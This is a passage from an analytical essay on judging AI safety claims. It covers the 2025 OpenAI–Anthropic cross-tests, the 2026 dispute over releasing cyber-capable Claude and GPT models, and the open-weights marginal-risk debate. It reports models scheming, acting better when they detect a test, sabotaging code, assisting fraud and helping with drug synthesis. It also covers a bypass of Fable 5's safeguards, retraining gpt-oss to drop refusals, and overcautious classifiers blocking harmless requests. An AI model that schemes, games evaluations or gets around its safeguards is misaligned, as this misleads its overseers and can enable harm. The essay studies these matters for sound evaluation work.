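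The companies disagreed more seriously about o4-mini. OpenAI found that it generally resisted jailbreaks, but Anthropic found that it would help with drug synthesis or planning an attack, often with little persuasion. VentureBeat listed o4-mini among the models that resist jailbreaks, while Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) listed it among those more willing to cooperate with abuse. The results probably differed because OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, while Anthropic simulated longer conversations, some of them with permissive instructions from the operator. A model can be good at spotting disguised requests and still comply with plain ones in some settings.

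Some of the differences came from the grading. OpenAI used an automatic grader for the jailbreak test. Its staff checked a large selection of the errors by hand and concluded that most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models came from the grader's mistakes. In one test prompt, a landlord wanted a discreet way to turn away families, old people and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained fair housing rules.

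The design of the tests mattered too. OpenAI built several of its tests by searching for weaknesses in its own models, so a rival's models were likely to do relatively well on them. It also left out a channel for developers' instructions that its models have and Claude lacks. With that channel, o3 scored above 0.98 on a test of whether a math tutor gives away the answer. Anthropic's setup didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have made OpenAI's reasoning models perform worse. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the results. Most of these problems probably put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, although the grading errors were more common for Anthropic's.

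The scheming scores have a different weakness. OpenAI ran each of 13 scenarios 100 times, which gives 1,300 results per model but still covers only 13 scenarios. An average scheming rate of 5 percent could mean 5 percent in every scenario, or 65 percent in one and zero in the other twelve. For this reason, OpenAI also published how many scenarios fell below certain rates. Some models also detected that they were being tested, and a model that detects this more often may look better behaved than it is.

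Both companies said their scenarios were artificial, and OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. Still, each published results that favored its competitor. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI reported that Claude was better at following the operator's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. Such praise is more credible from a competitor than from the company that made the model. OpenAI's remarks about improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched a few weeks earlier, deserve less weight because GPT-5 wasn't part of the exercise.

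As of early December 2026, the companies don't appear to have completed a second round, though they came close. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this in September. According to a Chinese news brief on that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, lawyers for the two companies had discussed a binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, so the tests could not have informed the decision to release a model.

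*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a podcast's account that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan offers two plausible guesses about why. A company might fear legal liability if it released a model after a rival's written warning, or it might worry that the rival would train a cheaper model on its outputs.

Testing across companies has continued in other forms. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced four case studies in which models from several developers misbehaved, for instance by sabotaging code or assisting fraud. Anthropic chose the tests and reported the results itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Comparisons would be much easier if the three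 companies could agree on common tests and reporting rules.

### A better basis for comparison

Cyber tests already offer one fairly good example of comparable results. The security company Irregular developed CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to carry out a complete simulated attack. Each run is a single attempt and counts only if the model finishes the whole attack. Several AI companies have published scores, and Epoch AI checked with Irregular that the numbers were comparable.

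Anthropic reported 36.7 percent for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta reported 0 percent for Muse Spark, and Google reported 0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. An outside company designed the test, so none of the developers could tailor it to their own models. The same scoring rule applies to every model, and even the highest score is far below the maximum.

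However, Epoch AI's entry for the benchmark doesn't give the number of runs or the token budget. Each model would need about 300 independent runs to show that the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview is clearly more than chance, and about 85 to show the same for the larger gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The zeros are also hard to interpret, since a model that completes nine tenths of every attack gets the same score as one that can't begin. Gemini 3 Pro dates from 2025, so its zero is weak evidence of Google's position a year later.

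### Safety scores that rise with ability

A higher score on a hacking benchmark means a more capable model, but it is less clear what a higher score on a safety benchmark means. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just general ability. The title is their term for presenting improvements in ability as improvements in safety.

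The researchers took 26 chat models and 12 tests of abilities such as reasoning, general knowledge and math. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the table. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model for its time, scored 4.85, and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

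Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and used the Spearman correlation to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. It is 100 percent if the order is identical and around zero if the rankings are unrelated. They considered anything under 40 percent low. Two popular tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences, which many people treated as measures of alignment, correlated with capability at 78.7 percent (MT-Bench) and 62.1 percent (Chatbot Arena). The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so MT-Bench in particular looked like one more ability test. The two preference tests' correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same, at 79.8 and 61.5 percent.

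Suppose that, among earlier models, each extra point of capability came with 2 extra points on a safety benchmark. A company announces a model that scores 4 points higher on capability and 9 points higher on safety. We would expect 8 of those 9 safety points from the capability gain alone, so only about 1 is evidence that the company made special progress on safety.

The other 8 points may still be real. If a more capable model misunderstands its users less often, those users are better off whatever the cause. But the same model could do more damage if someone misuses it, which a test of helpfulness won't reveal. A correlation also can't show that ability caused the higher scores, because companies that can afford to train large models may spend more on safety as well. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because the benchmark could be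 measuring nothing useful.

Their figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and later tests suggest that the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of safety. In OpenAI's half of the 2025 exercise, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest scheming rates, so better reasoning didn't reliably make a model safer. Anthropic's sabotage test shows why adjusting for ability can matter when a high score is bad. The Claude models succeeded most often, but after the testers adjusted for general ability, o4-mini was relatively effective at sabotage.

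Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. A company that wants credit for safety work could also compare its new model with an older one of similar ability, if it has one, under the same test conditions.

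## Test the claim that a model is too dangerous for general release

The rules for comparing scores became important in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should have access to a model very good at hacking. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a program in which organizations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organizations have access. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

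Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing". On April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT subscribers. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk "High", one level below its top rating, "Critical". Two weeks later, OpenAI also restricted a model, offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests than the standard GPT-5.5, only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure.

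### What each company claimed

In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Anthropic called Mythos Preview "a leap" in the ability to find weaknesses in software and exploit them. It said it had no plans to release this particular model to everyone. But it hoped to offer models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", as Willison quotes it. This rationale contains at least three claims:

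- Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws. An outside tester with access to the model could show this to be false.
- No safeguards available in April would have reliably stopped misuse. This would be false if existing filters had held up against skilled attackers, but only someone with inside access could have tried them on this model.
- A head start lets defenders repair enough software to matter. We can check this only later, by counting the repairs they finish before attackers get a similar tool.

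OpenAI explained its own policy on May 7 in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). It wanted to help "defenders find and fix weaknesses faster", and said that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, what they are targeting and whether they have permission. Its policy depends on two claims:

- GPT-5.5's safeguards are good enough for the general public.
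- Identity checks can pick out defenders who can be trusted with a version that refuses less.

All five claims could be true together. If Mythos Preview was clearly the better hacker, it may have needed stronger safeguards than GPT-5.5, and both companies could have been right. If the two models were equally capable and equally well guarded, either Anthropic was too cautious or OpenAI was too careless. Much of the argument that spring was therefore about whether the models were equally capable. Altman's remark was about Anthropic's motive, which doesn't affect whether any of the claims is true.

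### Three runs out of ten, or two

The first independent evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Mythos Preview before the launch. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

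AISI made the test easier than most real attacks. It gave the model access to the network at the start, left the network without active defenders, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The test is good evidence that Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models, but much weaker evidence of what it could do to a bank with a security team on duty.

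AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reported that GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in 2 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which test one skill at a time, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 68.6 percent. The Decoder noted that this gap was within the margin of error. Skeptics then argued that OpenAI had sold an equally capable model to the public without causing a catastrophe, so Anthropic must have been exaggerating.

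Neither result could support that argument. Two identical models that each finish the attack a quarter of the time would get different scores in about four of every five comparisons of ten runs each. By the method used earlier for confidence intervals, 3 of 10 is consistent with a true success rate from 11 to 60 percent, and 2 of 10 with a rate from 6 to 51 percent. Mythos Preview's true rate could have been anywhere from 26 points lower than GPT-5.5's to 44 points higher. AISI would have needed about 140 runs of each model to show that a 10-point gap was more than chance.

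The expert tasks have a similar problem. In April, AISI had reported a score of 73 percent for Mythos Preview on its expert tasks. That differs from AISI's other figure for the same model by 4.4 points, which is more than the 2.8-point gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The skeptics also relied on results from the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI later tested the newer, stronger checkpoint and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial systems that no model had completed before. The table shows how many runs each model finished, with 95 percent intervals for its true success rate.

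| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", early Mythos checkpoint | 3 of 10 (11 to 60 percent) | 2 of 10 (6 to 51 percent) |
| "The Last Ones", newer Mythos checkpoint | 6 of 10 (31 to 83 percent) | 3 of 10 (11 to 60 percent) |
| "Cooling Tower", newer Mythos checkpoint | 3 of 10 (11 to 60 percent) | 0 of 10 (0 to 28 percent) |

GPT-5.5's score on "The Last Ones" rose from 2 to 3 between the two reports, a change as large as the original gap between the models. Even the newer Mythos checkpoint's lead of 6 to 3 is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in four. Across both simulations, the newer checkpoint finished 9 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 20. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve, so the results suggest, but don't prove, that Mythos Preview was better.

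The skeptics could hardly have avoided the mistake about checkpoints. AISI's first report used the name "Claude Mythos Preview" for the model it tested, and Anthropic used the same name for the stronger version it gave partners. The mistake still matters because Anthropic's decision was about the partners' version. Anyone who uses a score to judge a release decision should first check that the tester had the version the company released or withheld.

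### Exploiting flaws and finding them

In June, Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. A flaw might be a line of code that mishandles unusual input, and an *exploit* is a working way to take advantage of it. An attacker needs both, but a defender can often repair a flaw without writing an exploit.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of this trend line and GPT-5.5 about 3, which are the estimates given earlier. Mythos Preview's score in April was therefore the score the trend would have reached around November.

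The intervals around the two estimates overlap, and the index depends partly on tests that AI companies designed or ran. One of the largest jumps came on Anthropic's own test of attacks on smart contracts. But there were also large jumps on AISI's simulated networks, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's tests alone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that, in other work by Anthropic, a Mythos model needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Overall, there is good evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually skilled at writing exploits.

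It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations had publicly recorded. The number was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. Both counts will probably grow, because a flaw can take a while to appear in the public records.

A rise of 262 percent means about 3.6 times as many flaws, but the organizations were also spending much more on the search. Suppose a company used to spend $10,000 a month on an older model and found 10 serious flaws. If it spent $36,000 a month on the same model and found flaws at the same rate per dollar, it would find 36, even though the model had not improved. Glasswing partners could draw on up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI was paying for similar work through its Daybreak program. But companies usually find fewer flaws per extra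 dollar once the easy ones are gone, so spending may not explain the whole increase.

The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, finding those flaws didn't require a model that only a few companies could build. However, recognizing a flaw in a short piece of suspicious code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. AISLE's result is therefore more informative about Mythos Preview if the small models did most of the searching.

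Mythos Preview also found little in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. It reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it, so it may have had few flaws left for even a far better model to find. The result fits Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but it can't show how Mythos Preview would do on ordinary software.

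Glasswing partners were more enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, though the model didn't find any new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but its claim covered OpenAI's models too. Epoch AI warns that these partners aren't neutral, since Anthropic gave them free credits.

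Settling the matter would require running Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget. Anthropic has a private benchmark that comes close, in which a model must find a flaw in a program and then crash the program. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8. That is a real improvement, but the test also partly measures skill at exploiting flaws.

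Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. This could save both engineers and attackers a lot of time. If each report takes two hours to check, confirming ten flaws takes about 22 hours when nine reports in ten are correct, but 200 hours when only one in ten is.

Anthropic's first claim held up well for exploits but remains unsettled for finding flaws. The exploit results are evidence against dismissing the whole claim as hype. The rise in recorded flaws doesn't prove a leap unless the extra spending can be ruled out as the cause.

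### When a capable model should stay restricted

Even a very capable hacking model isn't necessarily too dangerous to sell. If a company could block every harmful request and no honest ones, it could offer the model to anyone. Restricting access is easier to justify if the safeguards are weak, attackers can't soon get an equivalent model elsewhere, and the people who do get access can put it to good use.

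In April, outsiders had little evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic said it needed better ones, but outsiders couldn't check whether its existing filters would have been enough because they had no access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that it was releasing GPT-5.5 with its "strongest set of safeguards to date". That phrase compares the safeguards with OpenAI's earlier ones and doesn't show whether they were strong enough for this model. If Mythos Preview was several months ahead at writing exploits, the same filters might have been adequate for GPT-5.5 but not for Mythos Preview.

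Outsiders could check a company's prediction of how quickly rivals will catch up. On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months and could release them without adequate safeguards. If only one or two companies have such models in June 2027, the prediction was wrong. But "Mythos-class" is Anthropic's name for a tier of its own models, so to score the prediction fairly, someone would have to choose a test result that counts as Mythos-class and decide how many companies count as "many".

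Based on Epoch AI's figures, a company in OpenAI's position might catch up sooner. GPT-5.5 was about 4 months behind Mythos Preview on the index, so on trend, OpenAI would have matched Mythos Preview around late August. In fact, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 80 days after Anthropic's original announcement. OpenAI reported that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploits for a web browser's JavaScript engine, while using about a third as many output tokens.

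ExploitBench is only one test, and OpenAI decided which results to highlight. OpenAI also said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of exploits in two browsers, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. Still, Anthropic probably could not have kept this level of ability scarce for much longer, whatever it did with its own model.

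A rival company that sells an equivalent model with good filters gives attackers much less than one that sells it without them. OpenAI built filters into GPT-5.6, so OpenAI's progress didn't make Anthropic's restriction pointless, though an equivalent model without effective filters would have come much closer to doing so.

If rivals catch up quickly, the restriction harms honest users less, because they can soon use a similar model, but it also gives defenders a shorter head start. Anthropic said on June 2 that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the slow part was now checking, disclosing and repairing them. If the partners could repair 1,500 a month, more than 7,000 would remain after two months. The number of repairs is therefore the best measure of whether the head start worked, but Anthropic's announcement gave only the number of flaws found.

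Finally, who gets access matters. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so. They were based in more than 15 countries, and many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It makes sense to choose companies whose software many others rely on, because one repair can protect everyone who installs the update.

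But Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need access to the most advanced tools. About 200 partners is at most 0.1% of that number. AISI had found that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, whose operators are among the least likely to become partners. Routine security updates would protect some of these networks better than access to Mythos Preview would. Still, OpenAI reasonably argued that limiting access keeps useful tools from defenders.

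A short restriction was reasonable because there was evidence that the model was unusually skilled at writing exploits, and Anthropic was unsure about its safeguards. But this doesn't show that Anthropic's choice was the only responsible one. A long restriction would have needed more evidence that the partners were fixing flaws quickly enough to justify making everyone else wait.

### Did the companies contradict themselves?

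A company can change course without contradicting itself if it said in advance what would change its mind and that then happened. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed course during this dispute, and the American government then limited what each could release or asked it to hold back.

OpenAI's restriction on GPT-5.5-Cyber fits its claim that safeguards make general sale acceptable, though it looks hypocritical after Altman's remark about Anthropic. OpenAI said the new version was mainly trained to refuse less and wasn't meant to be much better at hacking than the standard one. It was selling the version with more safeguards to the public and keeping the more permissive one for people it had checked. But the restriction weakens Altman's criticism, because OpenAI was now also saying that a model could be too risky for unvetted users.

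Anthropic changed course on June 9, when it launched a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. The versions differ only in their safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called *classifiers* look for risky requests, including most requests about biology and chemistry, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

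Axios pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering all existing safeguards inadequate to releasing a public version in less than three months. That is quick, but it is consistent with what Anthropic said in April. It didn't plan to release Mythos Preview itself, but it hoped to release models of this class once it had better safeguards. The model it released, Fable 5, was new and had new safeguards.

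The launch is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic had said a week earlier. On June 2, it wrote that general release would require "highly robust safeguards" that it had not yet developed and that, as far as it knew, no other company had either. By then, it had been testing Fable 5's safeguards with outside groups. The most charitable explanation is that Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and decided to launch once they were strong. Fable 5's classifiers were deliberately overcautious and sometimes blocked harmless requests, though Anthropic said they intervened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Even so, a reader of the June 2 announcement would reasonably have expected a longer wait.

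The new safeguards explain Anthropic's decision only if they worked. The company offered security researchers rewards for getting past them, and reported that more than 1,000 hours of attempts had produced no *universal jailbreak*, a method that makes a model behave as if its safeguards weren't there. An outside partner found that Fable 5 refused every harmful cyber request in its test, even when the partner used one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But Anthropic also disclosed that AISI had made some progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

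A record of no successful attacks has a margin of error, just as a score of zero does. If attackers succeed at a steady rate, no successes in 1,000 hours is consistent with a true rate as high as about one every 330 hours. Ten people working full-time would reach 330 hours in less than a week. The tests suggest that a casual user is unlikely to defeat the safeguards, but they are weaker evidence that a patient criminal group would fail. Anthropic itself said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

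By mid-June, Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing their best hacking models in much the same way, with a guarded version for the public and a more permissive one for vetted users. They still disagreed about how cautious the public version should be, but much less than they had seemed to in April.

### When the government stepped in

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

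In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later explained that researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners, had used the method to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The first statement had mentioned the flaws but not the code.

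Anthropic's main defense was about *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that all eight of the other models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the incident in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. Anyone with access to those models and the report could check this.

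But Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got from the model, so it can't rule out that someone else could use the same method to get something worse. Anthropic argued that the method worked only on requests in the "safety margin", the harmless or nearly harmless requests that the company blocks as a precaution. To check that, a tester would have to try the method on more dangerous requests.

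Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and more help with testing. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

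The new classifier only partly explains the return. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, blocking one more method was probably a modest improvement. The government may have changed its mind because it understood the original report better, or because of Anthropic's promises. Governments need to give safety reasons that outsiders can check, just as companies do, but this one never published a detailed reason for the order, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

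Anthropic's objection to the order was compatible with its caution in April. It had originally withheld a model for lack of adequate safeguards, and it now argued that a narrow bypass didn't make its new safeguards inadequate. It had also said publicly that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, and it complained that this order didn't meet that standard.

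On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to only a small group of government-approved partners at first. A source told Axios that they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials were therefore treating the two companies' models as broadly similar. But the source gave no test results, so this was weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 than the published benchmarks.

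OpenAI agreed to the request but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. In its June 26 announcement, it gave a second reason for a phased release, that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use the model. This resembles Anthropic's April argument for caution. But OpenAI had made clear that it preferred broad access, so the limited release doesn't prove that it had come to agree with Anthropic.

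After government testing and further meetings, OpenAI said on July 7 that it would release all three GPT-5.6 models publicly on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the government. A White House official disputed that, saying companies didn't need permission and the testing was voluntary. If the official was right, OpenAI could have refused the request, so the two-week delay was partly its own choice. If OpenAI had no real choice, the delay is evidence of the government's view of the risk but very weak evidence of OpenAI's.

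## Test claims that publishing a model's weights is safe or unsafe

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off when the American government ordered it in June 2026 to keep the model from foreign nationals, but a company can't switch off a model whose weights it has published. Salesforce's decision to publish CTRL's weights in 2019 was just as irreversible, but the models that companies publish today can do far more, for criminals as well as for honest users.

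### What each side claims

In an open letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because many people could inspect them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their strongest models closed, citing misuse and the fact that nobody can take back released weights. OpenAI gave one of the clearest statements of the case against open weights when it published two open models in 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that attackers could retrain the models to get past refusals or to cause harm, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add safeguards or "to revoke access".

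Meta's argument combines two claims:

- Outsiders will find faults that the developer missed.
- Finding those faults will make people safer.

The argument for keeping weights private combines four:

- Attackers can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.
- The developer can't take the model back.
- Safeguards work better on a company's own servers.
- The model would let attackers do harm that they couldn't do otherwise.

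Anyone can check whether outsiders find faults in a model by counting the faults they report that the developer confirms. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) caution in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that publishing weights makes inspection possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. Answering some questions, such as where a model picked up a bias, also requires the training data, which companies often keep private.

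It is less clear that finding a fault makes people safer. If researchers discover that an open model gives dangerous medical advice, the developer can publish a corrected version and honest users can switch to it, but an attacker who prefers the faulty version will keep it. The argument that wide inspection improves safety is therefore stronger for accidents than for deliberate misuse.

On the other side, attackers can almost certainly remove the safeguards, and the developer almost certainly can't recall the model. Neither fact shows how much harm will follow, because a harmless model is just as hard to recall. Keeping a model on the company's own servers reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, the safeguards on closed models fail too. Most of the dispute is therefore about the last claim, which concerns what attackers could do with the model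 that they can't do already.

### The marginal risk method

Anthropic made an argument about marginal risk when it defended Fable 5, but the idea had already been central to the debate about open weights for years. Kapoor and colleagues turned it into a method with six steps. (One of the 25 authors worked at Meta, and several others at organizations that build or host open models, though anyone can apply the method and reach the opposite conclusion.)

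1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding flaws and writing malicious software need separate analyses.
2. Estimate the existing risk, before counting any open models.
3. List the existing defenses, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition, bearing in mind that defenders can use the models too.
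6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. None of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had made things worse, though that didn't make them wrong.

They then tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated tools that search software for flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people with no skill make them of a specific person on an ordinary laptop, and users could easily get around the safeguards.

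The low rating for flaw-finding dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense. By 2026, Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company's network, and AISLE had reported that small open models recognized some of the flaws in Anthropic's demonstrations. The rating needs to be redone. The method allows for this, since its last step is meant to show when a conclusion is out of date.

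### How the baseline changes the answer

Two careful people can apply the method to the same model and disagree, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose criminals break into small clinics' networks to extort money. With web search and ordinary hacking tools, they would succeed 100 times a year. Open models that anyone can already download have raised this to 150.

A company now wants to publish the weights of a better model. If the clinics did nothing, the criminals would break in 160 times. But the clinics would use the model to find and fix their weak points, which would prevent 15 of those break-ins. The company could instead keep the model on its own servers. The clinics would get the same help, and filters would stop most of the criminals from using it.

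| Situation | Break-ins a year (invented) |
|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary tools only | 100 |
| Existing open models as well | 150 |
| New model with open weights | 145 |
| New model only on the company's servers | 138 |

A critic, the company and a rival can all make correct but different claims about break-ins after the weights are published, because each uses a different baseline. The critic can say that there will be 45 more than if criminals had only the open internet, the company that there will be 5 fewer than there are now, and the rival that there will be 7 more than if the company had kept the weights private.

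The best baseline depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know whether this release will make clinics less safe than they are today should compare it with existing open models. Someone choosing how to release the model should compare open weights with the filtered service. Here, that comparison also shows that the clinics' benefit didn't depend on open weights. The open internet is a sensible baseline for judging open models as a group, but using it to judge only the newest model attributes the effects of earlier open models to that one.

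A serious weakness of comparing each model only with existing open ones is that small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. If five companies publish models in turn, and each model adds 10 break-ins a year, each company can truthfully say that it added little, even though together they added 50. The method also doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, and it can't count dangers that nobody has thought of.

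### OpenAI trains its own model to be dangerous

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran one of the most thorough tests of marginal risk that any company has described. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. But a determined attacker will remove the refusals first, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of what they could do with the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to measure how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss.

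OpenAI's researchers took a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it stayed as capable as before. They then made separate versions with extra training in biology and in hacking. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

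For comparison, they used OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, and Kimi K2, from the start-up Moonshot AI. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

| Test of the retrained gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
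| Biology, OpenAI's four main tests | One point better on one, worse on the others | The most capable in general, often by little |
| Biology, four tests with SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional hacking puzzles | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Simulated network attacks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

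OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, so OpenAI concluded that it was below High as well. OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss added at most slightly to what open models could do in biology.

The conclusion about other open models depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work. OpenAI added them and found that they were competitive with gpt-oss, so gpt-oss looked like a smaller step than it would have a few weeks earlier.

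The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training but did not do the same for its rivals' models. It therefore probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of them, which makes the result more reassuring. But this also means that the rival models' worst case was higher than their scores, and nobody could recall those models either.

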